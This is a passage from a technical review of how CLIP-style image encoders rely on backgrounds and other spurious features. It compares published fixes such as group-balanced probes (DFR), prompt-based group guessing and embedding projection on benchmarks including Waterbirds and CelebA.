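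Bhalla and colleagues deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". The probe's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% on waterbirds on land and fell only from 98% to 97% on landbirds on land. The gain is well beyond sampling error, and deleting a few forest words could hardly have removed much information about the birds. So the probe had been using the forest as evidence for "landbird".

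The probe still misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land. It may still be using other words for land scenery, and the rarity of waterbirds in the training data also pushes it towards "landbird". Bhalla and colleagues give no results for birds on water, where words like "ocean" would be misleading.

The same kind of edit can improve zero-shot classification. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits ViT-B/32 embeddings into 50 learned concepts and reports that removing the background concepts improves zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%.

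### How nearly a scene is the sum of its parts

Subtracting a background makes most sense if the encoder adds it in the first place. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tests this with 300,000 composites, each made by pasting a random object from MS-COCO onto a random scene from Places. Let $v_a$ be the embedding of the object alone, $v_b$ that of the scene alone and $v_{ab}$ that of the composite, all scaled to length one. The additivity score is the cosine similarity between the composite and the sum of its parts:

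$$S = \frac{v_{ab}^\top (v_a + v_b)}{\lVert v_a + v_b \rVert}.$$

With ViT-B/16 encoders, the average score is 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP. Encoders trained on ImageNet labels score 0.72 or 0.75. MAE and DINOv2, which were trained on images alone, score 0.73 and 0.66. A score of 0.82 means an angle of 35 degrees between the composite and the sum, so CLIP's scene embeddings are only roughly additive.

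High scores can also arise without any additivity. If all of an encoder's embeddings point in similar directions, a composite will resemble the sum of any two pictures. Suppose that every pair of unrelated inputs has cosine similarity $c$. An unrelated third input would then score

$$\frac{2c}{\sqrt{2 + 2c}}$$

against the sum of the other two. Zaazou and Thomas repeat the additivity test on text, using pairs such as "bird" and "swamp", and there they also report the similarity between the two words. Taking that as $c$ gives a rough baseline:

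| Text encoder | Similarity of the two words | Score expected of an unrelated phrase | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Word2Vec, an older method, gives each word one fixed vector, while the language model BERT produces vectors that depend on the surrounding words. CLIP's text encoder is clearly additive by this measure. The larger SigLIP 2 text encoder has a high score, but that score is even closer to its baseline than BERT's is.

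The image scores have no matching baseline. For another CLIP model, Bhalla and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.3 between photographs. At that similarity, an unrelated picture would score only 0.37, so CLIP's 0.82 reflects the contents of the scene. In a simpler test, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The best-fitting weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings had weights of 0.48 and 0.45 and a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the joint embedding. SigLIP 2 may score higher than CLIP on images partly because its image embeddings lie closer together, as its text embeddings do.

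If the embedding of a scene is roughly $f + b$, with $f$ for the bird and $b$ for the background, any linear score splits in the same way:

$$w^\top v \approx w^\top f + w^\top b .$$

Because the embeddings are roughly additive, moving a bird from a background with embedding $b$ to one with embedding $b'$ changes its score by about $w^\top (b' - b)$, whichever bird it is and whether the weights $w$ come from text or are fitted to images. Either classifier is unaffected by the background only if its weights are nearly orthogonal to the differences between background embeddings. Additivity explains why a linear classifier could avoid using the background, but it does not make either classifier more likely than the other to do so.

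### Retraining the encoder to ignore backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas use additivity to build a new encoder, with a method they call background-invariant anchor pre-training. They paste one cut-out bird onto $K$ random backgrounds, embed the composites with the original encoder and average the results:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (f + b_k) = f + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k .$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the average of all backgrounds, which is the same for every bird and so cannot help classify them. The bird's average embedding, scaled to length one, is its anchor. The second stage pastes the bird onto new random backgrounds and trains the encoder so that each composite's embedding points towards the anchor. The standard setup uses 5,000 cut-outs with ten backgrounds per anchor, and excludes birds that appear in the Waterbirds validation and test sets.

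Because the encoder has been retrained, its scores are not evidence about linear probes on the original frozen CLIP, but they help explain why those probes fail. When the training data have a 95% correlation, a probe gets 61.6% of its worst group right before the encoder is retrained and 92.1% after. When the correlation is 100%, it gets 24.5% before and 91.8% after. The probe trains on the same biased images in the same way in both cases, but a perfect correlation does little harm once the encoder has discarded most of the background.

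Much of the gain comes from the random composites. A control encoder trained on the same composites with class labels but no anchors reached 71.4% at 100%, which accounts for 47 of the anchor method's 67-point gain. The control's result depends heavily on the starting encoder, ranging from 64% to 87% across four pre-training sets, whereas the anchor method stays between 91% and 92%.

Zero-shot worst-group accuracy improves less, from 51.3% to 72.1%. The prompts' text embeddings are unchanged, and "waterbird" is still an awkward name for the benchmark's class.

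But the encoder also loses most of its knowledge of places. Its zero-shot accuracy falls from 81% to 1% on pictures of oceans, from 92% to 1% on canyons, and from 93% to 0% on classrooms. Accuracy on igloos falls only from 93% to 81%, perhaps because they look more like objects than scenery. This encoder would be a poor choice for a task in which the surroundings are informative, such as telling a stop sign from any other red octagon.

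### What pasted images can and cannot show

If a classifier's answer changes when the same bird is pasted onto a different background, the background (or the way the bird was pasted onto it) must be the cause. Ordinary photographs don't allow this inference, because a duck photographed on grass also differs from a duck on a lake in pose, distance and light. Composites are therefore better than natural photographs for testing whether a classifier uses the background at all.

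A good score on composites may not carry over to photographs, however. In one variant of the anchor method, Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random vectors at right angles, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. A probe on this encoder reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but only 11.7% on natural photographs of two other birds, the brambling and the bulbul. The full method does improve worst-group accuracy on natural photographs. Part of the variant's drop is unrelated to pasting, because bramblings and bulbuls are both landbirds and the variant trains the encoder to give all landbirds the same embedding, which discards the differences between the two species. A Waterbirds score cannot reveal this loss because the benchmark's labels only separate waterbirds from landbirds.

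*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, producing 33,000 images. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. A fall in accuracy on synthetic images doesn't by itself measure how much the model relies on the background.

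To find the cause of each error, they grouped the patches of an image into regions, blocked the encoder's attention to one region at a time and measured how far the similarity to the predicted class fell. By this test, the background caused only 15.6% of the errors, up from 9.1% on the original ImageNet photographs. Confusion between similar classes, such as one ape and another, accounted for 43.7%. The test probably undercounts errors caused by the background, because it attributes an error to the object whenever the object matters most, even if the background was enough to change a close prediction. Still, much of the 23.8-point loss may come from the editing, which can blur or alter the fine details that separate similar classes.

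Object size also matters, and composites usually hold it constant. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects, the background's share of the same model's errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%, and accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. The human figures in the COCO gender task fill up to three quarters of the frame's width or height. In a real photograph of a distant bird on a lake, the background fills far more of the picture, so a classifier may rely on it more than composites with large objects suggest.

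## Probes trained to treat groups equally

On CLIP's ViT-L/14 embeddings, the ordinary probe gets 72% of its worst Waterbirds group right, compared with 91% once the scenery is erased. Both results use the same encoder, so part of the gap may come from how the probe weights its inputs. A group-balanced probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to data in which every group counts equally, can test this.

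In the Bayes' rule model from the theory section, the best classifier's weight on the background is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the correlation strength. When all four groups are the same size, $p$ is 50% and the weight is zero. Balancing the groups also makes the two classes equally common, so on CelebA the probe loses its strong tendency to predict "not blond".

### Deep feature reweighting

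Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed the best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It works as follows:

1. Collect images with both a class label and a group label, usually from the validation set, and compute their embeddings.
2. Draw a random subset with the same number of images from each group, which means keeping all of the smallest group and discarding most of the others.
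3. Fit a logistic regression to the subset, with a penalty on the size of the weights. Choose the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled images left out of the fit.
4. Repeat with ten different subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced subset has 532. On CelebA the smallest group has 182 and the subset has 728. Both subsets have fewer images than the 768 dimensions of a ViT-L/14 embedding, so a linear classifier can almost certainly fit any labels on them, and the penalty matters a great deal. Averaging helps because each subset discards most of the larger groups. One draw uses 133 of the 467 landbirds on land, but ten draws together use about 96% of them. Since the heads are linear, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores.

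Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to find out what robust training changes in a network. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds once with ordinary training and once with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Refitting the last layer of each network with DFR changed these scores to 91.1% and 90.0%. The ordinary network had represented the birds just as well, but its last layer had weighted the features badly.

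CLIP was not trained on these benchmarks, so it has to be tested separately. The table gives published DFR scores, with the change from each paper's ordinary probe in brackets.

| Benchmark | Encoder | Source | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet | Dai and Joshi | 80.4 (+19.0) | 94.2 (−2.4) |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues | 73.2 (+65.3) | 83.8 (−9.7) |
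| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | Dai and Joshi | 85.7 (+13.4) | 97.5 (−0.4) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | Zhu and colleagues | 89.7 (+23.8) | 97.8 (+0.2) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16, LAION | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 91.3 (+29.7) | 93.4 (+13.6) |
| Waterbirds | SigLIP 2 | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 92.2 (+24.8) | 94.6 (+11.0) |
| CelebA | ResNet | Dai and Joshi | 89.8 (+50.9) | 91.4 (−3.9) |
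| CelebA | ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues | 80.0 (+68.1) | 92.8 (−1.9) |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | Dai and Joshi | 89.4 (+42.2) | 90.7 (−4.1) |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | Zhu and colleagues | 85.6 (+57.3) | 90.8 (−3.9) |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues | 83.1 (+7.7) | 88.3 (−6.1) |
| MetaShift | ViT-L/14 | Zhu and colleagues | 92.3 (+7.7) | 97.0 (+0.3) |
| COCO gender | ViT-B/16, LAION | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 66.8 (+43.4) | 74.2 (+16.9) |
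| COCO gender | SigLIP 2 | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 71.4 (+39.1) | 75.2 (+16.3) |

Worst-group accuracy rises in every row and, except on MetaShift, exceeds the scores that these papers and Zhang and Ré report for plain class prompts on the same encoder. This includes the CelebA and COCO gender tasks, where the ordinary probe usually scores far below the prompt. Modified prompts can still score higher. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, Setlur and colleagues' prompt, which includes an instruction to ignore the context, scored 86.7%, slightly above the 85.6% that Zhu and colleagues got with DFR. On MetaShift, the plain prompt scores three points higher than DFR with ResNet-50 and one point higher with ViT-L/14, but three points is only about two photographs in the worst group.

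The four rows from Zaazou and Thomas show large rises in average accuracy because their test sets are balanced, so minority groups count as much as majority groups. Their scores probably also benefit from fine-tuning the encoder before refitting the last layer, as in the original recipe. Dai and Joshi updated only the linear layer, so their 85.7% is better evidence about frozen CLIP. That is 13 points higher than their ordinary probe scored with the backgrounds intact. Erasing the backgrounds raised the ordinary probe's score by 19 points.

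### Twenty-nine facial attributes

Dai and Joshi also used DFR to test how much information a single CLIP embedding contains. They chose 29 CelebA attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women, from subtle ones such as narrow eyes and straight hair to obvious ones such as eyeglasses and hats. For each attribute, they fitted a new linear head to the same ViT-L/14 features, using four groups defined by gender and the attribute. Worst-group accuracy exceeded 75% for more than 25 of the 29 attributes. For the five easiest, worst-group and average accuracy both exceeded 95%.

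A feature can be spurious for one task and essential for another, so an encoder that discarded gender would be less useful. The test suggests that CLIP doesn't have to discard it, because a linear head can usually predict the attribute without relying much on gender.

Dai and Joshi give no ordinary-probe or zero-shot scores for the full set of 29 attributes, so their results don't show how much balancing helped on most of them. They do report accuracy on the minority group for two more hair colours. DFR raised it from the ordinary probe's 88.2% to 95.5% for black hair, and from 76.8% to 95.4% for brown.

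DFR has been described as usually the best that a linear layer can do, but a better-trained head can beat it. On Waterbirds with CLIP's ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues got 73.2% with DFR and 86.8% with another linear head that also used the true group labels. A low DFR score is therefore weak evidence that the embedding lacks the information.

### Using CLIP to guess the background

DFR needs someone to label the background of each image. Prompting for Robustness, the correction that Setlur and colleagues propose, gets those labels by prompting CLIP, which identifies backgrounds much more accurately than birds.

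The user first describes the spurious attribute in words. For Waterbirds the prompts are "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest", and CLIP assigns each training image to one of them. The guessed background and the known class label together put the image in a guessed group $\hat G$. A linear head $f$ on the frozen image features then minimises the loss of the worst guessed group:

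$$\min_f \max_{\hat G} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x \in \hat G\right].$$

Training uses the group DRO algorithm, which keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of the groups with the highest current loss. A difficult group can therefore count for more than an equal share.

The head reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA. With the true groups, the same procedure reached 93.2% and 90.8%. Replacing all the human background labels with two prompts therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by two to three points.

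Using guessed groups does surprisingly little harm, given that even a few wrong guesses can badly contaminate a small group. Suppose that CLIP misreads 4% of the backgrounds in each training group, in line with its average accuracy of 96.3%. It would then put 42 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water into the guessed group "waterbird on land", along with 54 of the 56 that belong there, so nearly half of the guessed group would be wrong. The head still benefits, presumably because waterbirds on land are far more common in the guessed group than among all waterbirds, where they make up 5%.

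Setlur and colleagues bound the increase in worst-group error by CLIP's error rate in guessing the attribute, plus the ordinary error from limited data. But their proof uses the average rate of wrong assignments over all images in place of the rate within each group. As the example shows, the two can be 4% and 44%. The experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

Prompting for Robustness also requires the user to know what the spurious attribute is. In one medical example, the known attribute was the presence of chest drains, which treat collapsed lungs and so make the diagnosis easy to guess from an X-ray. Setlur and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to mark the drains in 2,400 X-rays. A head on features from MedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images, then scored 68.6% on its worst group, compared with 51.8% for the ordinary probe, with almost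 no change in average accuracy. However, there are no public human labels for the drains, so GPT-4V's guesses also define the test groups.

### Finding exceptions through mistakes

When the spurious attribute is unknown, the images a classifier gets wrong can stand in for the minority groups. For example, if a classifier relies on the background, most of its errors will be birds shown on a background that is unusual for their class. *Just Train Twice* used this idea for whole networks, and several methods apply it to linear heads.

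Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer with more weight on examples that the ordinary model classifies badly. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, Zhu and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 73.4% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA, better than the ordinary probe but well below DFR. Zaazou and Thomas report 89.1% on Waterbirds with ViT-B/16, again probably after fine-tuning. Their AFR result for SigLIP 2 on COCO gender must contain a misprint, because the average accuracy (56.8%) is lower than the worst-group accuracy (68.6%).

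Zhang and Ré combined DFR with groups inferred from zero-shot CLIP. They split each class into images that zero-shot CLIP classified correctly and images it misclassified, then balanced the four resulting groups. Duplicating images from the small groups worked well on CelebA, raising worst-group accuracy to 89.6% with ResNet-50 and 83.7% with ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, duplicating images gave 65.9%, the same as the ordinary probe, and discarding images from the large groups lowered it to 51.9%.

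Zhu and colleagues measured how well zero-shot CLIP's mistakes identify the exceptions. With ResNet-50, the misclassified images in the Waterbirds training set included 26 of the 56 waterbirds on land (46%), the worst group. Only 16% of the misclassified images belonged to that group. Zero-shot CLIP makes mistakes for many reasons, including vague class names and a badly placed threshold, so using its mistakes to balance training does not balance the groups.

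### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Zhu and colleagues designed Project-Probe-Aggregate to make the mistakes more informative. It deliberately builds a classifier that relies on the background.

The first step is to remove from each image embedding whatever lies along the text embeddings of the class names. If the rows of $Z$ are those text embeddings, the projection is

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1} Z,$$

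and the method fits a linear classifier to $\Pi u$ instead of $u$. With much of the information about the bird gone, the classifier has to find some other way of predicting the label. Zhu and colleagues analyse this with linear regression. Removing a useful core feature changes the weight on a spurious feature from $\gamma$ to

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s},$$

where $r_s$ is the part of the spurious feature, and $r_o$ the part of the removed contribution, that the remaining core features cannot explain. If water tends to accompany the removed waterbird signal, $r_s^\top r_o$ is positive and the classifier puts more weight on water. On the Waterbirds training set, the mistakes of this classifier included 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and 44% of the flagged images belonged to that group.

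The second step fits a linear head that predicts the inferred group instead of the class. Each class has two inferred groups, the images that the biased classifier got right and those it got wrong. During training only, the method adds $\tau \log \beta_g$ to the score of group $g$, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the data. Without this term, the head would learn to give groups low scores just because they are small. The last step sums the weights of the two groups in each class, which leaves an ordinary linear probe with one weight vector per class.

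Zhu and colleagues state that with $\tau = 1$ and the true groups, this gives the lowest possible error averaged equally over the groups, but that is not true in general. The best classifier adds the probabilities of the image under the two groups in a class, whereas adding their scores amounts to multiplying those probabilities. The two rules agree if the bird and the background contribute separately to the log-probability, because the background's contribution is then the same for both classes and cancels. Real embeddings may come close to this, and the best values of $\tau$ in the experiments ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, near the predicted 1.

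The worst-group scores with ResNet-50 show what each step contributes:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| projection, no correction for group size | 54.4 | 29.4 | 86.2 |
| correction for group size, no projection | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| both | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| correction with true groups | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

The correction for group size produces most of the improvement on Waterbirds, while both parts are needed on CelebA. With both, knowing the true groups adds at most 2.5 points. The full method also scores between 83% and 88% on Waterbirds with four other CLIP encoders, so the result doesn't depend on the unusually poor ResNet-50 baseline.

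### Averaging with the prompt, and adapters

A cheaper remedy is WiSE-FT, the mixture of probe and prompt that Zhang and Ré tested. Apart from the scaling of the image embedding, averaging the two classifiers' outputs is the same as averaging their weights:

$$w_c = \alpha\, w_c^{\text{probe}} + (1 - \alpha)\, w_c^{\text{zero-shot}} .$$

The mixture can beat both classifiers when they err in opposite directions, as they do on CelebA. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the mixture has the same worst-group and average scores as the ordinary probe, 65.9% and 97.6%. The tuning evidently gave the prompt little or no weight. Both classifiers use the background, so there is no obvious way for a mixture of them to cancel its effect.

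Using a more flexible classifier than a linear probe does not by itself solve the problem of poor worst-group accuracy. Zhang and Ré trained an adapter, a small network that transforms the image embedding before comparing it with the text embeddings of the classes. Their adapter had one hidden layer of 128 units and left CLIP frozen. Trained on the average loss with ViT-L/14, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.4% on Waterbirds but only 36.7% on CelebA.

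Their contrastive adapter changes the training. It takes an image $u$ that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong, together with $P$ images of the same class that CLIP gets right (the positives $p$) and some of the nearest images from other classes (the negatives $m$). Writing $s$ for cosine similarity after the adapter and $t$ for a temperature, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \log \frac{e^{s(u,p)/t}}{e^{s(u,p)/t} + \sum_m e^{s(u,m)/t}} .$$

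Minimising this loss moves the misclassified image towards the rest of its class and away from similar images in other classes. The adapter also trains on the ordinary classification loss, using equal numbers of images classified correctly and incorrectly with the prompt.

With ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter reached 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the contrastive loss alone gave 75.2% and choosing difficult examples alone gave 56.3%. On CelebA, the figures were 51.4% and 84.5%, so most of the gain there came from choosing difficult examples, which rebalances the data. On Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, where the groups do not predict the label, the contrastive adapter did worse than an ordinary one.

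The results with ViT-L/14 put the adapter beside the linear methods. The last column says where each method gets its groups for training.

| Method | Source | Waterbirds, worst / average | CelebA, worst / average | Groups for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| group DRO | Setlur and colleagues | 93.2 / 94.4 | 90.8 / 92.3 | human labels |
| Prompting for Robustness | Setlur and colleagues | 91.1 / 94.3 | 88.1 / 92.0 | CLIP's guess at the attribute |
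| Project-Probe-Aggregate | Zhu and colleagues | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 | mistakes of a biased probe |
| AFR | Zhu and colleagues | 73.4 / 88.2 | 70.0 / 85.2 | mistakes of an ordinary probe |
| DFR, duplicating images | Zhang and Ré | 65.9 / 96.1 | 83.7 / 91.2 | mistakes of the prompt |
| probe and prompt averaged | Zhang and Ré | 65.9 / 97.6 | 80.0 / 87.4 | none |
| contrastive adapter (nonlinear) | Zhang and Ré | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 | mistakes of the prompt |

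The best linear heads match or beat the adapter. For a more direct comparison, Zhu and colleagues applied their own correction to an adapter on ResNet-50. The adapter scored 78.2% on Waterbirds, 91.5% on CelebA and 87.7% on MetaShift, while the linear version scored 84.3%, 91.1% and 90.8%. On these benchmarks, the ordinary probe does poorly because of the data it learns from, and adding a hidden layer does little to help.

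### Editing the training embeddings

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) changes the embeddings the head trains on instead of reweighting them. The method fits a linear head to a class-balanced sample of training embeddings for a few steps, then measures the head's loss on a "hard set", the highest-loss validation images in each class. It differentiates through the fitting steps to find how a small change to each training embedding would affect that loss, and moves the embeddings to reduce it. It repeats the cycle with a new hard set each time.

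Editing the embeddings this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.4% to 80.5% with features from ViT-H, a larger CLIP model. On an altered CelebA, in which 98% of the training images fit the usual pairing of gender and hair colour, it rose from 50% to 81%. The test set for that version has 100 people in each group, so each score has a standard error of four or five points. The CLIP experiments don't include DFR, but the Waterbirds score is lower than the DFR scores for the smaller ViT-L/14, so there is no evidence yet that editing CLIP embeddings works better than balancing them.

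Yazdan Parast and colleagues compared HSFM with DFR on a fine-tuned ResNet-50. The two methods scored within a point of each other on Waterbirds and CelebA. On a version of MetaShift with only 81 validation images, HSFM scored 77.2% and DFR 72.8%, perhaps because DFR had to fit its head to those few images.

### Group labels in the validation data

Many of these methods are described as needing no group labels for training, but they still use them to choose settings. Zhang and Ré, Zhu and colleagues, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues all select models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires a group label for every validation image. On CelebA, that means 19,867 labels, which a user could instead use to train a probe with DFR.

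The validation images can also help without labels. Half of the Waterbirds validation images show a bird on the wrong background, compared with 5% of the training images. HSFM draws its hard set from these unusually plentiful exceptions. If the validation set resembled the training set, about 60 of its 1,199 images would be exceptions, including about 14 waterbirds on land. A balanced subset for DFR would then contain 56 images instead of 532.

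The BAR benchmark gives some idea of how a method performs without this help, because it has no validation set. Zhu and colleagues therefore used the last checkpoint and set $\tau$ to 1. With ResNet-50, Project-Probe-Aggregate scored 76.8%, compared with 54.9% for the ordinary probe and 74.4% for the prompt. With ViT-L/14, it scored 91.5%, compared with 89.0% for the probe and 81.7% for the prompt. It came first in both cases, but led the better baseline by only about 2.5 points.

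### The cost in average accuracy

If new images resemble the training data, the background helps predict the label, so a probe that ignores it loses useful information. In the Bayes' rule model, average accuracy falls from 96% to 84% when the classifier stops using the context. The drop is this large because the core feature in that model is noisy. CLIP's ViT-L/14 represents birds well enough that DFR changed average accuracy on Waterbirds by less than half a point in both papers that tested it.

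Average accuracy falls more on CelebA, mostly because blond hair is rare. In Dai and Joshi's test with ViT-L/14, DFR lowered average accuracy by 4.1 points, or roughly 800 additional errors among 19,962 test images. The number of blond men it classified correctly rose from 85 of 180 to at least 161. The new worst-group score of 89.38% corresponds to a whole number of correctly classified people in either non-blond group, but not in either blond group. The balanced probe therefore probably does worst on a non-blond group, where it now mislabels some people as blond. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error matters to the user.

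### When there are no exceptions

All of these corrections need some images in which the usual correlation fails. At a correlation strength of 100%, the minority groups are empty, so there are no such images to reweight. Zaazou and Thomas leave DFR and AFR out of their tests at 100% because earlier work had found that both fail without minority examples. Their ordinary probe gives a good idea of how group balancing would perform, because it already balances the two classes, which is the same as balancing the two groups that remain. It classifies only 22 to 31% of its worst group correctly on Waterbirds.

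Guessing the groups doesn't solve this either, because the few "waterbirds on land" found by Prompting for Robustness would all be waterbirds on water whose background CLIP had misclassified. Mixing the trained model with the prompt can also fail. Zaazou and Thomas's version of WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes the encoder, scores 22.0% on Waterbirds when the correlation is 100%, while the prompt alone scores 51.3%. If the validation data contains no exceptions to the correlation, there is no way to tell that the prompt should get more weight.

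A few images that break the spurious correlation may be enough, at least for choosing between methods. Zhang and Ré trained their contrastive adapter on just 100 Waterbirds images, only one of which came from the smallest group. The adapter's worst-group accuracy was still 20.8 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's, though they had the full set of group labels for validation.

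## Zero-shot classifiers corrected without task labels

All the corrections for linear probes need labelled images, which zero-shot classification does not use. Corrections for zero-shot classifiers instead change the wording of the prompts or edit the embeddings. Most still need extra information, such as the name of the spurious attribute or even its value for each test image.

### Naming the background in the prompt

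The simplest correction is to write a prompt for each group, such as "a photo of a waterbird on land", and assign each image the class named in the best-matching prompt. In Zhang and Ré's tests on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points with ResNet-50, but only from 25.7% to 27.4% with ViT-L/14. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) reports that group prompts raised it from 27.9% to 43.5% with ViT-B/32 but lowered it from 27.3% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14.

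A little algebra shows why the effect is so erratic. Suppose that the text encoder adds up the two parts of the prompt, so that class $y$ on background $a$ has the vector $t_y + t_a$. The best match for an image $u$ is then

$$\max_{y,a}\,(t_y + t_a)^\top u = \max_y t_y^\top u + \max_a t_a^\top u,$$

and the winning class is the one that the plain prompts would have chosen. Naming the background can change the answer only to the extent that the encoder is not additive. CLIP's text encoder is roughly but not exactly additive, as Zaazou and Thomas found. When the two classes have similar scores, a small departure from additivity can change many answers, for better or worse.

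When Setlur and colleagues told CLIP to ignore the attribute, the worst-group score rose substantially only on CelebA, by nine points. This gain is weak evidence that CLIP followed the instruction. The starting score of 77.69% corresponds to a whole number of people in either non-blond test group but in neither blond group, so the worst group was probably non-blond, and the plain prompt's main fault was probably labeling too many people blond. Any wording that made CLIP less likely to answer "blond" would raise that group's score. It would also raise the average, which did rise by nine points, because most people in the test set are not blond.

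### RoboShot

RoboShot, the method that Adila and colleagues propose, gets its corrections from a language model. The user asks it for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and it might answer "water background" and "land background". The difference between the text embeddings of those two phrases, scaled to length one, is a harmful direction $v$. A second question, about the true characteristics of the birds, produces helpful directions $u$ in the same way. RoboShot then edits the image embedding $x$ in two steps:

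$$x \leftarrow x - (x^\top v)\,v, \qquad x \leftarrow x + (x^\top u)\,u .$$

The paper works through an example in which the image embedding of a landbird over water is 0.7 parts water and 0.3 parts landbird. The waterbird prompt is 0.4 parts water and 0.6 parts waterbird, where waterbird is the negative of landbird, and the landbird prompt is the exact opposite of the waterbird prompt. The waterbird prompt scores $0.4 \times 0.7 - 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.10$ and the landbird prompt scores −0.10, so the classifier wrongly predicts waterbird. If the language model supplies an imperfect harmful direction of 0.9 parts water and 0.1 parts landbird, projecting it out of the image embedding leaves −0.02 parts water and 0.22 parts landbird. The landbird prompt then scores 0.14 and the waterbird prompt −0.14, so the classifier correctly predicts landbird.

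Both steps are linear in $x$, so the corrected classifier is still a single direction in the embedding space with its threshold at zero. A linear probe could have the same weights, but RoboShot sets them using a language model's output instead of labelled images.

With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 27.3% to 45.2%, while average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.9%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.3% to 82.6%, and average accuracy also rose. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 27.9% to 54.4%. Removing only the harmful directions gave 50.4%, while adding only the helpful ones gave 30.2%.

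The results depend heavily on the quality of the advice. The 54.4% came from ChatGPT's answers, while GPT-2's gave 39.9%, LLaMA's 36.5% and Flan-T5's 32.4%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was lower with Flan-T5's answers than with no correction. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.3% from a rerun of RoboShot with ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds.

### Shifting the embedding

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, move the image embedding instead of projecting it. Let $v_a$ be the text embedding, scaled to length one, of a prompt for background $a$, such as "a photo with a water background". Every image with that background moves by the same amount:

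$$u \leftarrow u - \lambda_a v_a, \qquad \lambda_a = \mathbb{E}\left[u^\top v_a \mid a\right].$$

The shift is motivated by a model in which the background adds a fixed amount, plus noise, to one coordinate of the embedding. In this model, the best shift cancels the fixed amount.

What does this do to the classifier? If $d$ is the difference between the waterbird and landbird prompts, the new score is

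$$d^\top u - \lambda_a\, d^\top v_a .$$

The second term is the same for all images with background $a$, so the method keeps the original direction but uses separate thresholds for birds on water and birds on land. It cannot change the ranking of two birds on the same kind of background. Yet when Lu and colleagues supplied the true background of each image, the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds rose from 31.9% to 78.8%. The plain prompts must already rank birds within each background fairly well, and much of their failure comes from using one badly placed threshold for both backgrounds.

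The first version of the method needs the true background of every test image, a heavy requirement that a group-balanced probe does not have once it is trained. A second version uses CLIP to predict the background from the prompts. It reached 61.6% with ViT-L/14, but with ResNet-50 it scored 34.1%, slightly worse than the uncorrected 35.4%. Lu and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise the backgrounds. With 1,000 labelled backgrounds, its predictions brought ViT-B/32 close to its score with true labels. On CelebA, where CLIP recognises gender very accurately, using predicted labels instead of true ones lowers the score less. ViT-L/14 rose from 73.4% to 84.6% with true labels and to 82.0% with predicted ones.

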